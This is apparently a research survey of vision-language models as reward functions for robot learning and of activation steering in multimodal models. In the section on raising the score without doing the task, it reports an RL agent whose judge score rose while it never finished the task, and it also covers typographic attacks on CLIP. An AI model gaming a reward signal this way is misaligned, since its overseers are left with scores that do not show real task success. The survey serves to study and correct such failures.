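
Similarity rewards are much faster to compute than rewards that need a generative model to caption each image first. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and the captioning model about 2 seconds. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid for 10 million steps. Processing that many images one at a time would take about 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with the captioning model. In *Reward-Zero*, CLIP was also better at detecting progress, although the test covered only 18 steps forward in six episodes. Its signal was noisier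 for fine manipulation, where the relevant objects are small or partly hidden. In *MARVL* (2026), a CLIP reward likewise failed to track progress while a robot pressed a button correctly.

### Goals that no single image shows

A similarity reward depends on one image at a time, so it can't express some goals. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that should keep moving clockwise around a ring. If every step forward raised the score, the starting position would have to score higher than itself after a full lap. Agents trained on scores for single images failed at this task, while agents rewarded for the change between two images learned it. For the same reason, VLM-AR3L has a second network that compares the current image with the one 16 steps earlier.

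Running has a similar problem. Suppose the most typical running pose has a similarity of 0.30 to "running", and the average over a whole stride is 0.25. An agent that freezes in the typical pose then gets more reward than one that runs. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this failure and use videos instead of single images. They record the agent from four sides, use a dual encoder for video to measure how similar each video is to a description, and train a network $f$ to predict from the robot's state how relevant that state is to the description. They report consistently better results than with the image reward of Rocamonde and colleagues or with RoboCLIP across 19 simulated tasks, including walking, running and handling objects.

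The description doesn't replace the hand-written reward in their method, though. The agent still receives a task reward, for example for its forward speed, and the video score adds a term that encourages states like those in the best videos so far:

$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is a state from one of those videos and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The formula contradicts Luo and colleagues' claim that this term vanishes automatically once the agent's behaviour matches the best videos. If $f(s) = f(s')$, the term equals $\log\tfrac{1}{2}$, or about −0.69, and it still increases with $f(s)$. Its influence weakens as the agent improves, but a conflict between the description and the task reward could persist.

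### Raising the score without doing the task

Using a concept direction as a reward is a harsher test than any check on a fixed set of images, because an agent searches for whatever gives the highest reward and so tends to find the reward's mistakes. A direction can have a nearly perfect AUROC even if its highest-scoring images don't show the concept. If one image in 10,000 wrongly scores higher than every image of the goal, an agent earns the most reward by reaching that image and staying there.

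The early studies provide little evidence on whether an agent's real success rate can fall while its CLIP reward keeps rising. Baumli and colleagues saw no such case, but they limit this claim to their training budget. Their episodes also ended as soon as the agent received a reward, so it could not collect the same false reward repeatedly. Rocamonde and colleagues left the question to future work and recommended monitoring agents by independent means.

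In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. After each episode, they gave the video to the generative model Qwen3-VL and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The agent's score from the model rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. On another task, placing a can in a bin, the model wrongly labelled 26.1% of the clips of unfinished attempts as successes, often because the robot had only picked up the can.

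Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction until the model judges a few demonstrations correctly. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps a wording if it increases

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished attempts that the judge rejects and TPR the share of successes that it accepts. The small weight on successes reflects how much more harmful a false reward is than a missed one. For the can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the judge now recognised only 68.8% of the successes, down from 100%. Both figures come from the demonstrations used to choose the wording, so the judge probably makes some false positives on new videos.

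The best wordings named visible conditions, such as a mug standing fully under the coffee machine. Some of them wrongly described a blue stick as red. As with CLIP's tuned captions, a wording can work well without being true, so someone reading the instruction could misunderstand what the agent had learned to do.

In the simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points. Most of the other automatic rewards, including RoboCLIP, led to almost no success. RoboCLIP compared the agent's video with a demonstration in this test, so its failure isn't evidence about rewards specified by text.

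### Results on real robots

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well generative models judge real robots. They collected 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot, with human-checked scores from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete), and had 22 models predict the scores. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and the worst model by 1.61. No model was reliable on every group of videos. Gemini 3 Pro's average error, for example, was 0.37 on one group and 1.49 on another. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

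The researchers also trained two models on 45,000 scored episodes. Few existing robot videos show failures, so the team made more failure examples by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of any model tested, at 0.67.

They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, and measured the success rate in 20 attempts.

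| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 on the videos, a quarter of a point more than RoboReward 8B. Even this small difference made it almost useless for teaching the robot to move the monkey. More accurate rewards also produced better agents in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. Learned scores for partial progress also worked better than learned yes-or-no judgements and nearly as well as the true reward.

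However, RoboReward 8B was one of the rewards that led to almost no success in the simulated tasks of Gumbsch and colleagues, perhaps because it had learned from videos of real robots. Their own method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. With 20 demonstrations and a rewritten instruction, the robot succeeded about as often as one trained with a manually defined test for success.

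## Can a concept direction change what a model does?

While a reward changes an agent gradually through training, steering changes a model's output immediately by editing its internal representations as it runs, without changing its weights. Adding a direction that detects wheels to a representation sometimes makes the model behave as if the picture contained wheels. But a direction can detect a concept well and still work poorly for steering.

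Suppose a network has two activations. The first is the strength of wheels plus the brightness of the picture, $w + b$, and the second is the brightness alone, $b$. The direction $(1, -1)$ reads wheels perfectly, because $(w + b) - b = w$. Adding that direction to the activations gives

$$(w + b + 1,\; b - 1)$$

which is what the network would produce for a picture with two more units of wheels and one unit less brightness. The direction that adds wheels and nothing else is $(1, 0)$, but brightness would distort its readings if one used it as a detector. A trained linear classifier tends to find the first direction. The second is the average activation of pictures with wheels minus that of pictures without them, provided both sets are equally bright on average.

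The later layers also have to use the direction. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested this on generative models small enough to run in a car. They used a driving simulator to make pictures that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead or which of a truck's indicators is on. They then trained linear classifiers to read the difference from the models' activations. In some cases the classifier was right but the model still answered the question wrongly, which they call a cognitive failure.

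The researchers also added the classifiers' weights to the activations while the models described a picture. This could change, as intended, whether the description included an object, how many there were, and which side of the road it was on. In one example a pedestrian disappeared from the description, and in another, one person became two. The method failed to change which way a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, which the classifiers had also detected poorly. Some edits had odd results. For example, removing a traffic barrel from one model's activations added a barrier and a fence to its description.

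### Adding, projecting out and rescaling

The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to a representation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Projecting out $v$, as in plain concept erasure, barely changes an input that lacks the concept. With a sparse autoencoder, one can instead change the strength of a single feature, whose direction is $n_j$, from $f_j$ to $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - f_j)\,n_j$$

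With $s = 0$ this removes the feature, and with a large $s$ it boosts it.

The strength of an edit has a limit, because the later layers only work well on representations similar to those from training. If $h$ has length 10 and is perpendicular to a unit vector $v$, adding $50v$ gives a vector whose cosine with $v$ is 0.98. The later layers then receive nearly the same vector for every input, and information about the rest of the image is lost. Confining the added vector to directions that images and texts share makes the result more like a real image embedding, but a large enough multiple will still outweigh the original representation.

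### Projecting a bias out of CLIP's captions

CLIP's zero-shot classifier can rely on things that have nothing to do with the class. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, it does badly when the background doesn't suit the bird. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, remove such influences with text alone. They write captions for the irrelevant attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and put their embeddings in the columns of a matrix $A$. They then apply the following projection to the embedding of each class caption:

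$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Projecting only the caption embeddings gives the same dot products as projecting both the caption and image embeddings, because $(P_0x)\cdot(P_0z) = x\cdot(P_0z)$ for any image embedding $x$ and caption embedding $z$.

This projection is crude, because it removes everything the two captions contain, including whatever they have in common. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a correction based on pairs of captions that should mean the same once the attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the differences between the two embeddings in each of $n$ pairs, the calibrated matrix is

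$$P^* = P_0\Big(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For a single pair with difference $d$, the new factor divides the component of a caption's embedding along $d$ by $1 + \lambda\|d\|^2$ and leaves anything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. If $\|d\|^2$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 90, a tenth of the component along $d$ remains.

They tested both versions on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair, and gender was the irrelevant attribute. The table gives the accuracy of two CLIP models on the worst of the four combinations of class and attribute.

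| Captions | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.6% | 45.3% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Plain projection | 48.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 76.1% |

Calibration helped in all four cases, and average accuracy changed by about two points at most. The evidence on plain projection is less clear. The two entries of 61.4% also have the same average accuracy and the same gap between average and worst group, so one of them is probably a copying error. The only firm evidence that plain projection can do harm is therefore a small loss on CelebA with the larger model. The best method trained on labelled images still did better than calibrated projection, with worst-group accuracy of 83.7% to 90.0%.

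Someone has to know about a bias before they can write captions for it. I know of no direct retest of the calibrated method. Two later studies removed concepts from image representations instead, and found smaller gains or more side effects.

### Editing pictures with captions

Text directions had an early success in image editing with StyleCLIP (2021). It edits pictures made by StyleGAN, which generates a picture, such as a face, from a list of style values. One version of StyleCLIP takes the difference between two captions' CLIP embeddings, then measures how nudging each style value moves the generated picture in CLIP's embedding space. It edits the values whose effects match the difference between the captions. CLIP is used only to select the edit, which the generator's own controls carry out. Most of the successors cited in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text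 Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) work on diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Concept Sliders (2024) trains a small add-on to the generator for each attribute, and a 2026 method by Ekin and Gandelsman interpolates between text embeddings.

### Steering through sparse features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many sparse features can control CLIP's output. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the layers of a small CLIP image encoder. They then set one feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is the sum of the squared changes. If a feature moves all the probability onto $n$ words equally, the score is about

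$$n\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

so their cut-off of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words.

Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 moved all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon". Many others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words. The score also doesn't account for what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can pass.

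Joseph and colleagues compared steering autoencoder features with steering individual neurons, using a sample of a quarter of each. The 12,288 sampled features gave access to about 550 words, and the 192 sampled neurons to about 50. The neurons therefore reached more words per unit, but the autoencoder has the advantage of offering many more units to choose from.

Joseph and colleagues used labelled images to find the features that were more active when a misleading attribute was present, then set those features to zero to remove it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer. For CelebA, they reversed Chuang and colleagues' task by predicting gender with blond hair as the misleading attribute, and worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages fit a group of 180 images, so the gain would be six images. When they let accuracy on other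 groups fall by up to 4%, the best results were 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Calibrated projection had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23 to 34 points without labelled images, though with other versions of CLIP.

Sparse features worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a wrong class name on a picture to mislead CLIP. Setting 495 features to zero raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence that adds a trained token to the caption did about as well, and using both raised accuracy on the third set to 88%. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) edits sparse features without any labels and reports higher accuracy on three datasets, with smaller gains for a larger CLIP model.

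In Sparse CLIP, text and images activate the same features, so a word can be used to choose which features to change. Qin and colleagues connected it to the language model Llama 3.1 8B to build a model that describes pictures. To change a dog to a cat in the description, they set the features that "dog" activates most in the text encoder to zero, then set those for "cat" to 2.0. They tested this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random new class for each.

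The answers moved away from the true class and towards the new one. Changing more features or using a stronger boost increased this effect, but also increased the damage. At high strengths, the share of abnormally long answers, which they count as corrupted, rose sharply as they changed more features. They recommend a strength of 2.0 on only one or two features. Every test combined a removal with a boost, so the results can't show how well removal works alone.

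### Why an object may need more than one direction

Generative models usually receive a picture as a sequence of tokens, one vector for each small patch. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, edited these tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which gets them from CLIP's image encoder. In each of 150 photographs, the edit changed only the tokens covering one object, such as a truck. The edit succeeded if the model's caption then named a chosen object that wasn't in the picture, such as a giraffe.

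| Edit to the object's tokens | Captions naming the new object | Other words of the caption kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each with the new object's average token | 2.0% | 56% |
| Boost a sparse feature for the new object | 27.3% | 48% |
| Add a direction derived from text | 32.0% | 54% |
| Replace with tokens from a real photograph of the new object | 50.0% | 38% |
| Replace with random draws from a Gaussian | 59.3% | 38% |

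The Gaussian in the last row describes how the tokens of an object vary. From up to twelve pictures of giraffes, one computes the average token $\mu$ and the four directions $u_i$ along which giraffe tokens vary most, with variances $\sigma_i^2$. The new token for patch $p$ is

$$x_p = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_{pi}\,u_i$$

where each $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The method then rescales $x_p$ to the length of the token it replaces.

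This is because the patches of a real giraffe show different parts, such as a neck, a leg or a piece of hide, whereas copies of one vector are identical. The kind of variation also matters. With the average kept the same, random noise in all directions put the object in 13.3% of captions, variation typical of objects in general did so in 36.0%, and the object's own pattern of variation did so in 60.0%.

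The Gaussian leads partly because it is the more drastic edit, as the table's last column shows. When Bhattacharjee applied it to a fixed central square of 64 tokens, it kept 46% of the words and still succeeded 46.0% of the time, well above the sparse feature's success rate at a similar level of damage. The result also held with other objects and four other generative models, although some needed more than four directions.

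Removing an object was easier than inserting one. Projecting out a text-derived direction removed the object from 54.7% of captions, a higher rate than any single direction achieved for insertion, but this took a strength of 20. If the strength multiplies the part that projection subtracts, the edit reverses that part and makes it 19 times as long instead of deleting it. The captions kept 41% of their other words at this strength and 5% at twice the strength. Removal can succeed by damaging the tokens, whereas insertion has to produce tokens that the language model treats as a particular object.

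### Vectors that steer both text and images

Zeng and colleagues had much more success with single vectors. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights. For each of eight contrasts, such as happy and sad or clean and dirty, they made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of edited images. They averaged the difference in the model's activations across each set of pairs, which gave one vector from text and one from images. They then added each vector to the activations of the tokens being generated, in four consecutive layers (eight in Emu3.5).

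A judge model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked whichever of the steered and unsteered outputs showed more of the concept, and the researchers averaged the steering's success over a range of strengths. In UniAR's middle layers, vectors made from text steered pictures 84% as effectively as vectors made from pictures, and image vectors steered text 74% as effectively as text vectors. In the other two models, text vectors steered pictures better than image vectors did, though mainly because the image vectors were weak.

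Some concepts transferred only one way between text and images. Averaged over models and layers, text vectors for size worked slightly better on images than image vectors did (a ratio of 1.12), but image vectors for size had little effect on text (0.32). Vectors for left and right failed both ways, with ratios of 0.08 and 0.01. Dual encoders also handle left and right poorly.

The modality gap didn't prevent transfer. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Taking differences within each modality cancels this offset, and the resulting text and image vectors for happiness had a cosine of 0.47. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were almost perpendicular for every concept except colour, but many still transferred, so the two vectors don't need to be similar.

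The side effects depended on whether the model was producing text or pictures. At the strength that worked best on text, fluency fell to about three quarters of its normal level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Pictures kept about 90% of their coherence at a strength that gave over 90% of the maximum effect. Some vectors also caused unintended changes. For example, a vector made from English sentences and their French translations gave pictures French-looking streets but also made the people in them look more feminine.

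### Do the results conflict?

Bhattacharjee found single directions weak and Zeng and colleagues found them effective, but Bhattacharjee steered toward objects, such as a giraffe, and Zeng and colleagues toward properties such as "dirty". Applying the same push to every token makes sense for "dirty", which can describe a whole scene, but less sense for a giraffe, whose parts look different in different places. The tests for success also differed, since a picture only slightly dirtier than the unsteered one can count as a success, while a giraffe counts only if the caption names it. Bhattacharjee tested only objects, so the paper's title is broader than its evidence.

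Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, make the picture more complicated. They divide the activations of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL into 8,192 neighbourhoods, and a language model writes a label for a sample of them. To steer, they move every selected token part of the way towards the centre $\mu_k$ of one neighbourhood:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

Outputs were scored from 0 to 2 for how well they fit the label and how fluent they were. Editing the image tokens of a plain grey picture at layer 8 of LLaVA scored 1.31 with neighbourhoods made up mostly of image tokens, 0.09 with a direction computed from sentences, and 0.23 with a sparse feature. In a small test with human raters, moving tokens towards a centre scored 1.64, compared with about 0.3 for both the sentence direction and the sparse feature, and 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt.

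| | Bhattacharjee | Zeng and colleagues | Kachko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make a caption name an absent object | Shift an attribute of new text or a new picture | Make new text discuss a concept |
| Tokens edited | Those covering one object | All those being generated | All image tokens, all text tokens or both |
| Place | Mainly before the language model | Several layers inside the model | One layer inside the language model |
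| Measure | The caption names the object | A judge prefers the steered output | Fit and fluency at the best strength for each concept |
| Adding one direction | Weak | Effective for most concepts | Weak |

Sentence-based directions failed in LLaVA, which fits Bhattacharjee's result. Text vectors did work on pictures in Zeng and colleagues' study, perhaps because the models in that study generate image tokens with the same weights that generate text, whereas LLaVA only receives image tokens as input.

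The success of the neighbourhood centres is harder to reconcile with Bhattacharjee, who found that replacing tokens with a single average had almost no effect. One difference is that Kachko and colleagues never replace a token completely. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a fifth of each token remains, along with some of the variation between tokens. Their grey picture also contains no object that could interfere with the new concept, and they choose the best of 15 strengths for each concept, which inflates the result. The layer may matter too, although Bhattacharjee's repeated average also failed after the first layer of the language model. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. A good first test would be to move the truck's tokens part of the way towards a giraffe centre, in the same photographs and with one fixed strength.

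### Steering a robot that navigates by camera

Steering can also change actions. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose a robot's next moves from camera images and a written route. None of the steering directions in the paper comes from a dual encoder.

Researchers changed the movements of a model called DualVLN by using the vocabulary of the language model inside it. Each layer of that language model adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each of which favours certain words. The researchers found the vectors that favour words such as "forward" or "left" and set their strengths by hand. Boosting "forward" and suppressing "turn" raised the number of forward moves by 3.2% and cut left turns by 19.3%, but cut right turns by only 0.8%. Boosting "left" over "right" raised left turns by 7.8%. These figures are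 rough because they come from five episodes. DualVLN's commands are arrows rather than words, yet the words kept some influence on its movements after training.

The other experiment steered whether a model called AwareVLN writes out its reasoning before it acts, a behaviour that no picture caption would describe. The model wrote out its reasoning in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with an unfamiliar fisheye camera mounted lower down. Makowski and colleagues averaged its recorded internal states before reasoning and, separately, before direct action, then added the difference between the two averages at the first output token. The rate rose to 55% at a strength of 1 and 100% at a strength of 4, while random vectors had no such effect.

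In a later test on a real robot, AwareVLN first attempted each route without steering. When an operator judged that it had failed, steering made it reason and continue. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which fits 16 and then 32 successes in 43 trials. The second figure includes the routes that succeeded without steering, so about 16 of the 27 failed attempts succeeded after steering. Some of those might have succeeded anyway with more time, and this test had no comparison group that continued without steering or with a random vector.
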